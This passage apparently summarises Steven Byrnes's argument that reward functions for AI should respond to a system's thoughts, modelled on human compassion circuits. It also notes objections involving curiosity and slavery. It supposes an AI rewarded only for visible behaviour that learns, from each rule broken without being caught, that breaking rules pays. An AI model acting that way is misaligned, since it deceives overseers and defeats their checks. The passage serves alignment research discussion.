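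He thinks human compassion offers a partial model for a better approach. In his sketch of the brain, inborn circuits that detect faces, voices and touch train a system that recognises other people. This system updates only when someone is present, but it also responds when a person thinks about someone far away. Most people therefore do not learn to harm absent friends for their own benefit, even when they would go unpunished. If an AI were rewarded only for visible behaviour, each rule it broke without getting caught would teach it that breaking rules brings reward.

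On this view, the reward function has to respond to what the system is thinking, and the system has to update its desires only in some situations. Byrnes calls such rewards necessary but not sufficient, and says that one of them, curiosity, makes matters worse. Slavery, which the commenter mentioned to make a different point, also counts against relying on compassion alone, since owners were often in the presence of the people they enslaved and still did not learn to care about them.
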